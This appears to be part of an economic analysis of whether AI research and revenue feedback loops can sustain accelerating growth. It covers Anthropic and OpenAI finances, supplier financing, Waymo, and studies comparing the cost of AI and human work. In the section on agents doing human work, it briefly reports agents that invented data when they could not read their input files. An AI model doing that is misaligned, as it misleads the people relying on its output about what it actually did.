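The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. Efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year, so the paper puts the return at 1. The 6.5 comes from a comparison of past models, in which each doubling of training computing power has been accompanied by a rise of about 4.5 points, or 6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2. The paper assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal percentage increase in computing power.

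The threshold is therefore 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. If one point makes research 15% more productive, algorithms eventually become 15% more efficient than they would have been, which adds one more point, so k is 1.

To estimate the actual gain, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at the time had found no clear productivity gain from AI in engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

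At 9%, each point leads to roughly another 0.6 of a point. The research loop would more than double the effect of any outside improvement, but it couldn't sustain acceleration on its own.

The 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and the economists consider it very likely to be an overestimate. In a broader survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. The 9% figure also treats faster human work as if it were faster research, but researchers' salaries may account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one-third and people become four times as productive while everything else stays the same, research effort rises by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

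Another weakness is that the fourfold figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If the two models' scores differ, the gain per point would change.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain rose from 6% to 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The economists think the gain has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

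The 15% threshold is no more certain. The table below shows the same calculation with other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, under the same assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
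| 3 times | Initial training, the paper's choice | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be above the threshold. But research effort has probably accelerated too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The method for calculating the return to research also works only while growth is steady, so it becomes unreliable once growth accelerates.

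AI companies could provide most of the missing figures. Outsiders know little about how much computing power went into models trained since 2024, or about how the companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and data. They have no data on what the companies spend running AI for their own research.

Knowing what share of their research budgets laboratories spend on running AI would allow another check. The economists show that the research gain per point should equal this share multiplied by a factor that measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put the factor at 0.15 to 0.3. A gain of 15% per point would then require laboratories to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. If they spend a tenth, the gain is only 1.5–3% per point.

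An experiment could measure some of this directly by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power. The economists also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The comparison of 9% with 15% also leaves out the revenue loops. Cunningham and colleagues expected these loops to be slower, and nobody has good estimates of how strongly revenue responds to capability. In the invented example, a research loop of 0.60 was enough for acceleration because the revenue loops added 0.43. So even if 9% is right, it doesn't rule out acceleration in an industry that keeps buying chips with its earnings.

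### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

More AI researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for the same experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose that both contribute equally at first, and that AI then supplies ten times as much labour without any more chips for experiments:

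| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort | Further gain from 1% more labour (0.5% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.8-fold | 0.09% |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 0.76% |

The research loop soon loses more than 80% of its strength if the elasticity is 1/2, but gets stronger if it is 2. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity with two versions of the model, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

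A small experiment gives some evidence of diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people already compete to train as quickly as possible. Human work on this task costs roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one task, so it doesn't show how agents would do across a whole laboratory.

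Some algorithms may also need more computing power before they help at all. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of training computing power and algorithmic efficiency. With 100 units of each, capability is 10,000. Doubling only algorithmic efficiency changes nothing, but doubling both raises capability to 40,000. In that case, research can't keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, and the company has to earn or raise the money for more chips.

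Past algorithmic progress seems to have favoured large training runs, but that may be because laboratories were expanding and looked for algorithms that suited such runs. If chips were scarce, laboratories would have more reason to look for methods that work well with fewer chips, as university researchers already do.

Even if the total elasticity goes above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, with $60 million going to a process that AI can't improve and $40 million to one that it can. Making the second process ten times cheaper saves $36 million. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another $3.6 million, and the total cost can never fall below $60 million. Progress speeds up at first and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

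A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its natural limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. The economists expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, and less with designing a new kind of model.

The same unevenness could let AI speed up research without bringing in much more revenue. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms while improving slowly at the messier work that most customers would pay for. The research loop could then accelerate by itself, because it needs only the narrower skill. But the revenue loops would stay weak, and the company would still depend on investors for its next data centre. Local opposition might also stop a data centre that has funding. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition led developers to cancel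 at least 20 projects in the United States.

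## Company accounts: do AI revenues cover their costs?

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. They show that it earned more than it spent in the second quarter of 2026. An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when it made a loss again.

OpenAI is still private, so the evidence about it is weaker. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported on audited accounts that he had seen and that he said the Financial Times had verified. OpenAI's 2026 results come from press reports on an investor presentation, and its forecasts come from unnamed sources.

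The table's Anthropic figures come from the company's filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Kind of evidence |
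|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | −$0.55 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion | Company filing (half-year minus Q2) |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | Company filing |
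| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | −$21 billion | Audited but unpublished |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | About $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | Press reports on a presentation |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | Press reports on a presentation |

Headlines about Anthropic often gave a much larger figure, a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that is an accounting charge. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes they could swap for shares. When the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

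Anthropic therefore met Monroe's definition of economic criticality for one quarter. It might have met it in the third quarter too, because its costs included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations, according to the research firm Sacra. Without those charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

OpenAI is much further from break-even. Its third-quarter loss rises to about $13.5 billion if we include stock-based pay, as Anthropic's figure does. Together, the two companies spent about $1.52 for every dollar of revenue that quarter.

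### Running a model and paying for its training

Anthropic's revenue easily covers the cost of running its models for customers. The table below starts with that revenue, $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and subtracts one kind of cost at a time. Most figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The research cost is an estimate based on a calculation in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

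| After subtracting | Amount left | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of serving customers | $13.9 billion | 85% |
| Partner fees and marketing as well | $10.8 billion | 66% |
| All research and development as well | About $1 billion | 6% |
| Administration and everything else as well | −$0.7 billion | −4% |

A year earlier, only 12% of revenue was left after the cost of serving customers. But the 85% depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between customers and research, and it doesn't disclose its method. The figure also leaves out free use of Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost up to $640 million.

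Sales through cloud companies also make the 85% look better. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and a $20 marketing cost. A company that records only the $80 it receives has the same profit but less revenue. Futurum Group warned in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) that this makes Anthropic's revenue look larger than that of rivals that use the second method. The 66% is therefore the better measure of what Anthropic keeps.

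Anthropic doesn't publish what each model cost and earned, so we can't check directly whether a model repays its own training. We can set a hard test instead by charging the models on sale in the first half of 2026 for all the computing Anthropic used for training, research and internal purposes in that period, even though much of it went into models that weren't yet on sale. That computing came to at least $5.9 billion, which leaves $4.8 billion of the $10.8 billion. Subtracting researchers' pay and every other research cost still leaves about $1 billion.

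So Anthropic's models probably earn back their training costs, but they have to do so quickly. OnlyCFO points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would soon lose customers to rivals, whereas a software company can sell a finished product for years. Much of Anthropic's research spending is therefore closer to replacing worn-out machines than to expanding a factory.

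OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the company would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 brought in roughly $3 billion more than it cost to run during its few months as OpenAI's leading model. But OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out. If those estimates are right, GPT-5 was profitable to run but was replaced as the leading model before it had paid for the research behind it.

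### Profitable models, unprofitable company

A company can lose more money every year even if each of its models is a good investment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in an August 2025 interview with John Collison, the president of Stripe. In his simplified example, each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the next one costs ten times as much. The last two rows below, added to his example, show what happens if the company stops making its models more expensive.

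| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| 2027 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

Each model makes a profit, but the company needs $8 billion of outside money in 2025 because its revenue pays for only a fifth of the next model. Without investors, it could double its training budget every year instead of multiplying it by ten. In the terms used earlier, its own earnings give it a k of 2.

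The argument is sound, but it depends on the newest model doing as well as the earlier ones. If the $10 billion model earns only $8 billion, it loses $2 billion, more than the $1.1 billion combined profit from the two earlier models. When budgets grow this fast, most of the money a company has ever spent is in its latest model, so profits on earlier models are weak evidence of whether the whole investment will pay off.

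The last two rows are also optimistic because they assume that customers keep paying $20 billion a year for a model no better than the last one, even though rivals may still be improving theirs.

Anthropic's return to a loss in the third quarter had a different cause. The company buys most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged in the spring, revenue rose much faster than costs. By the summer, it needed more computing power than it had ordered. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which usually costs more per unit.

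Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by more than $3 for each extra dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. Between the second and third, revenue rose by only about $1.25 per extra dollar. At the first-half rate, partner fees and marketing would take about 24 cents of that. After subtracting the extra dollar itself, almost nothing would be left for other costs.

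The company appears to be approaching the point where another unit of computing power isn't worth its cost. But some of the extra spending went into research that may pay off later, and the high price of short-notice computing power may not last. One quarter's results can't show whether customers are running out of valuable uses for AI.

### Cash now and bills later

Anthropic takes in more cash than it spends. Its operating cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital because it rents nearly all its computing power. Sacra puts operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion, up from −$2 billion a year earlier.

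Cash flow can be positive while a company reports an operating loss, because pay in shares and some other costs don't use cash. Interest also helped Anthropic, which earned more than $1 billion of it in the first half on cash that came mostly from investors, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic is profitable and has spent very little money, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. This fairly describes its past, but by the autumn Anthropic had also agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

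Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic would then need revenue of about $177 billion a year, 2.6 times its third-quarter rate, to keep that quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, which produced a small loss. Revenue would reach that level in less than eight months if it kept growing at the third quarter's 47%, or in two and a half years at 10% a quarter.

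Anthropic can back out of some of its spending on computing power. From early 2027, it can cancel a contract with SpaceX for Nvidia chips on 90 days' notice. That contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can't normally leave its contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and it owes Amazon and Google minimum payments even if it doesn't use the computing power.

OpenAI's cash position is much worse. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites reports based on unnamed sources that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It expects revenue to triple over the same two years, from $35 billion to $105 billion.

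If customers pay in the same year that OpenAI records the revenue, these forecasts imply that it will spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Outside money or existing reserves would fund 56% of its spending in the first year and 28% in the second. OpenAI would come closer to covering its own costs, but only if revenue triples. An earlier presentation, from July, projected a total cash shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

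### Counting the data centres

A laboratory's accounts show what it pays for computing power, which may differ from what that computing power costs to supply. If cloud companies charge less than their costs to win customers, a laboratory can make a profit while the industry as a whole loses money. To test whether revenues cover costs across the whole supply chain, we have to ignore payments between AI companies and their suppliers and compare what final customers pay with the total cost of chips, buildings, electricity, staff and research.

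Nobody publishes accounts for the whole chain, so only a rough comparison is possible. The largest cloud companies spent $148.4 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $600 billion. If these purchases last six years on average, one year's worth loses about $99 billion in value annually. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $108 billion a year. That barely covers the depreciation on a single year's purchases, before the cost of electricity, staff or research.

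This doesn't prove that the supply chain loses money, because the cloud companies also sell AI services of their own and use their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing. But unless those other businesses can pay for much of the new capacity, AI revenue will have to grow several-fold to justify it.

The cloud companies have been able to build so much because their older businesses make a lot of money. Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025, according to its accounts, and $73 billion was left after capital spending. Amazon's generated almost $140 billion, but only $11 billion was left.

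In 2026 Epoch AI projected that the cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their cash flow by the third quarter. The companies' search for outside money fits that projection. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. By October, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), and SpaceX had agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

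### Has revenue grown exponentially?

Run rates go back further than quarterly accounts. The companies themselves stated the figures in the table below, except for Anthropic's first, which comes from the investment firm InterCapital, and OpenAI's last, which comes from press reports.

| | Around the end of 2023 | Around the end of 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
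| OpenAI | $2 billion | $6 billion | Over $20 billion | About $50 billion (October) |
| Anthropic | $0.087 billion | About $1 billion | $9 billion | $47 billion (May) |

OpenAI's revenue run rate has roughly tripled every year for almost three years, which is close to exponential growth. Its forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple again.

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the October figure was $20 billion lower than the one OpenAI had given investors a month earlier. The lower figure fits the accounts better, because a run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion a month, while OpenAI earned $10 billion in the whole third quarter, or about $3.3 billion a month.

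Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year through 2024 and 2025, and faster in early 2026. It then rose 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.6 in a year, less than half the earlier tenfold rate.

Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to disappointing models, a strong new model from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip, and he expected growth to pick up again. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% in the same quarter, so some customers may have chosen OpenAI instead. The two companies' combined revenue grew by 48%. Anthropic also says customers want more computing power than it can supply. None of these explanations requires the AI market to be close to saturation.

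Existing customers' spending is better evidence of marginal value. Anthropic's amended filing gives a net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. They evidently kept finding more work worth paying for. Better models probably created many of those uses, so this doesn't show what would happen if AI stopped improving. OnlyCFO also doubts that most customers' own revenue has risen, or their costs fallen, enough to match their higher spending. The growth also depends on relatively few buyers, since five unnamed customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

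Monroe claims that an industry that pays for its own expansion can't grow exponentially. The record so far neither supports nor refutes this, because investors paid for most of the AI industry's expansion.

### Who pays for the expansion

Anthropic passes Monroe's test for investment criticality. It raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 and another $107.3 billion in November, when it sold shares to the public and to a group of technology companies. The combined $172 billion is about five times its total costs for the first nine months of the year, and about 26 times the $6.6 billion of cash its operations brought in over the same period.

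Most of that money hasn't been spent yet, and Anthropic could have paid for its recent operations without it. Investors are paying for the computing power that Anthropic has promised to buy in the coming years. Anthropic may therefore have reached economic criticality at its present size, but it still needs investors to grow as fast as it plans to.

OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. Dina reports that the company has cut its latest funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time to join. Even the full amount would cover only half the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027. The company also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

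Even investors' confidence in Anthropic has fluctuated. In early October, people discussed a valuation of $2 trillion, but the company sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If enough investors change their minds, investment criticality can disappear within weeks, long before a data centre already under construction opens.

Critics also object that suppliers are financing their own customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. When Anthropic listed its shares, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of these companies supply Anthropic with chips or computing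 power.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the laboratory reports a successful funding round, but no outside customer has bought anything. The laboratory does have the chips, and may earn money from them later. If it doesn't, the chipmaker has in effect traded them for worthless shares, and its sales figures made demand look stronger than it was.

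The objection has limited force for Anthropic so far. Suppliers provided about a quarter of the money in the November offering. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion, and it spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. But its largest customers are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many of them also depend on investors' money.

The objection is stronger for OpenAI, whose revenue covers much less of its spending. Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, calculates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main investors. Supplier financing also makes it harder to limit the damage if growth stops, because a supplier that has invested in its customer could lose sales and the value of its stake in that customer at the same time.

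### Waymo as a test of Monroe's prediction

In 2023 Monroe thought Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had not yet reached criticality. He expected that when it did, it would raise billions and expand everywhere at once.

Waymo announced a $5.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and a $16 billion round in February 2026, which valued it at $126 billion. But it has expanded in stages. In February 2026 it served six metropolitan areas in the United States, and by the middle of the year Christiano counted eleven cities.

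| Date | Rides per week, according to Waymo and Alphabet | Average doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 4.5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 15 months |

Rides grew 40-fold in less than three years, but the percentage growth rate kept falling, so growth was sub-exponential over this period.

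Monroe could reply that Waymo still isn't profitable, so nobody has tested his prediction. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo but includes it in a group of smaller businesses, whose combined operating loss rose from $4.1 billion in 2023 to about $7.5 billion in 2025. About $2.1 billion of the 2025 loss was a one-off charge for Waymo employees' pay. Waymo gave about 15 million rides that year, so at an illustrative average fare of $20, its revenue would have been about $300 million. Waymo as a whole therefore very likely still loses money, although it may already make a profit on individual rides in its oldest markets.

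If so, Waymo raised its billions before it became profitable, the reverse of the order Monroe described. Its fundraising shows that investors expect profits, but not whether a taxi already earns more than it costs.

Waymo's staged expansion also suggests that money isn't the only limit on its growth. Before opening in a new city, Waymo has to obtain vehicles, build depots, test its software on local roads and satisfy regulators. These steps take time even with $16 billion available, so a profitable Waymo would probably still expand city by city.

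## Studies of tasks and small businesses: where AI costs less than people

Monroe expected growth to stop once no task remained that AI could do more cheaply than a person. Company accounts can't show how close that point is, because they record what customers paid for AI but not what the same work would have cost without it. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing costs task by task, and AI companies have put their systems in charge of small shops.

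### When a vision system is cheaper than a worker

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between the cost of human workers and the cost of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. They searched a US government list of almost 20,000 work tasks and found 414 in American businesses that a vision system might do, such as checking that a tray holds all the right items. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker had to be. Then they estimated the cost of building and running an equally accurate system for five years, and compared it with what a firm would pay workers to do the same task over that time.

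The study's example is a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, which costs the bakery about $14,000 a year. The study's standard system costs $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Over five years, with future amounts discounted at 5% a year, the system would cost $2.9 million and save the bakery $65,000. On these figures, a firm would need about 220 bakers for the system to pay for itself, not counting the cost of data or computing power.

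Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even size the minimum viable scale. Most firms are well below it. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The table shows what share of the pay for vision tasks goes to tasks that would be worth automating under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of pay for vision tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
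| Each firm builds its own systems (main estimate) | 23% |
| The same, but AI's work is worth twice as much as a person's | 30% |
| The same, with the most favourable change to any one cost | 33% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| One system for each task serves the whole US economy | 88% |

Vision tasks made up only 1.6% of all pay in these businesses, so the main estimate of 23% amounts to about 0.4% of pay.

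In the same study, some tasks would be worth automating even if a system cost $100 million, and others wouldn't be at $1,000. Between these extremes, the cost has to fall exponentially for the automated share to rise linearly. If systems got cheaper by the same percentage every year, AI would therefore take over roughly the same amount of work each year, which is slower than exponential growth. This supports Monroe's view of economic criticality better than the price of Copilot did.

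But the researchers counted only work that people already do. If cheap inspection led bakeries to check every loaf, the market could grow much faster than the automated share of existing work.

The cost estimates are also less certain than the precise percentages make them seem. The engineering costs come from a single case study of a project that predicted time series and didn't involve images. About 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, a range where the researchers had no data and had to extrapolate. Halving or doubling individual costs doesn't change the main result much, but lowering several together, as in the bare-bones estimate, gives 49%.

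The 88% is an upper limit rather than a forecast. To reach it, a supplier would have to find all the firms that need a task done, persuade them to buy and obtain their data. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the study's authors, adds that suppliers would have to keep prices competitive. A monopolist would charge more and stop before reaching 88%, as it would on the demand curve for AI work in general.

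The study assumed that each firm would adapt a small vision model to its own task, at 2023 computing prices. A firm can now send a photograph to a general-purpose model and ask what is wrong with the item shown. When that works without special training, the firm avoids most of the engineering cost, and its position is closer to the last two rows of the table. It won't always work, however. One manufacturer in the case studies wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs, and a general model is unlikely to have been trained on enough labelled pictures of those parts.

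### Automating part of a task

The 2024 study treated each task as either automated or not. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that study, also considers firms that automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Partial automation matters because raising accuracy from fairly good to nearly perfect can cost far more than reaching fairly good.

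Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for inspections and can choose between three systems:

| Share of the work AI takes over | Yearly cost of the system | Yearly saving after that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 90% | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 100% | $150,000 | −$50,000 |

The firm picks the second system and keeps people for the hardest tenth of the work, because replacing them too would cost another $105,000 and save $10,000. An industry selling such systems can therefore reach its stopping point while people still work on almost every task it serves.

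Li and colleagues estimated how much work an AI system saves at each level of accuracy, based on how much uncertainty it leaves for a person to resolve. They applied this method to 420 vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. When each firm decides for itself, the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation.

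That is less than half of the 23% from 2024, but the two estimates come from different models, so the difference doesn't mean that AI became less competitive in two years. Both groups found that sharing one system between many firms makes far more work worth automating, and in the newer model sharing also leads firms to automate a larger part of each task.

So the stopping point depends heavily on how AI is sold. Customers who share a model split its development costs, but each still has to pay to connect it to its own cameras, check its mistakes and change how people work.

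### Agents and people on the same work

Unlike vision systems, which do one narrow job, AI agents can use software and carry out a series of steps, so they compete with people on whole assignments. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues gave agents and skilled workers the same assignments in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. A person's work cost $24.79 on average, while an open-source agent did the assignments for $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model it ran on.

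Those figures suggest a saving of 90% to 96%, but the agents failed much more often than the people. Some invented data when they couldn't read the files they were given. A failed attempt costs more than the computing, because someone has to notice the failure and redo the work.

If the $2.39 agent succeeds half the time and a person redoes the rest at $24.79 each, the average assignment costs $14.79. That is $10 less than using a person from the start, before counting the cost of checking the agent's work. Checking would cancel the saving if it cost $10 or more per assignment, as it would if a person spent half as long checking each result as they would have spent doing the work.

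Computing can be expensive on long tasks. Two commenters on a technology forum, thelastgallon and nopinsight, discussed estimates that appear to come from the philosopher Toby Ord. By these estimates, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, more than a person would charge, and it failed half of them. These are second-hand figures for models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what today's agents cost. But they show that a single average price for AI work can be misleading, because the same model can be far cheaper than a person on one task and more expensive on another that takes slightly longer.

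Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that training a model to take more steps makes each attempt longer. But it argues that companies have probably made this kind of training much more efficient since o3. The forum reply to Ord's figures was that the cost of any fixed level of ability has been falling very fast. The research on prices shows how attempts can get longer while that cost falls.

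### Why studies of AI prices disagree

AI companies usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a word. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford report in which the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

A customer who wants a finished piece of work needs to know how many tokens it takes. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a lower price per token can come with a higher bill. Researchers also disagree about what to hold constant when they compare prices over time:

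| Source | What is compared | Period | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | The same model's price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% lower |
| Zhu | Price per token at the same capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% lower |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of the same test score, among the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% lower |
| Epoch AI | Lowest cost of the same test score | Since 2023 | About 92% lower |
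| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the highest-scoring model on a test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times higher |

The first two rows differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, so customers get more for their money even though posted prices don't fall. To measure this effect, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the capability of hundreds of models from their benchmark scores. Adjusted for capability, prices fell about 40% a year. This came entirely from better models, since the average posted price rose slightly.

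Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens each model used to complete a test and concentrated on the models that offered a given score at the lowest price. They found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate is thirteenfold, based on the cheapest model at each level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and game-playing (Pplware, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*). On one set of difficult science questions, a score that cost $0.30 a question with o3 in early 2025 cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

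Few customers save that much, because they would have to keep switching to whichever model had just become cheapest. Companies may also train models specifically for well-known tests, which lowers the cost of reaching a given test score more than the cost of useful work. Epoch AI also found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter at first, but by 32% a quarter two years later.

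The last row of the table seems to contradict the others. Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which the cost of computing a given answer falls to a tenth, but a slightly better answer needs 100 times as much computing. The best available answer then costs ten times as much as the old one did before the fall.

So marginal cost falls quickly for work AI already does well and can rise for work it has only just learned. A company that moves on to harder tasks each year may never see its average bill fall. Gundlach and colleagues linked about half of the best-value models' apparent progress on the science questions to higher spending per test, but spending mattered much less on mathematics and programming tests.

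They also tried to separate the reasons for the price fall. Better algorithms made a given result about three times cheaper each year, and better hardware lowered costs by about 30%. Competition explains much of the rest. For an AI company, better algorithms reduce costs, whereas competition only reduces what it can charge. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that customers have little reason to stay loyal when a cheaper and better service is always a few weeks or months away.

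The evidence is weakest for the kind of work that many customers pay for. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that costs on a test of real programming problems fell almost fivefold a year, but they had only 13 data points. Their 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall a year to a rise of nearly 50%.

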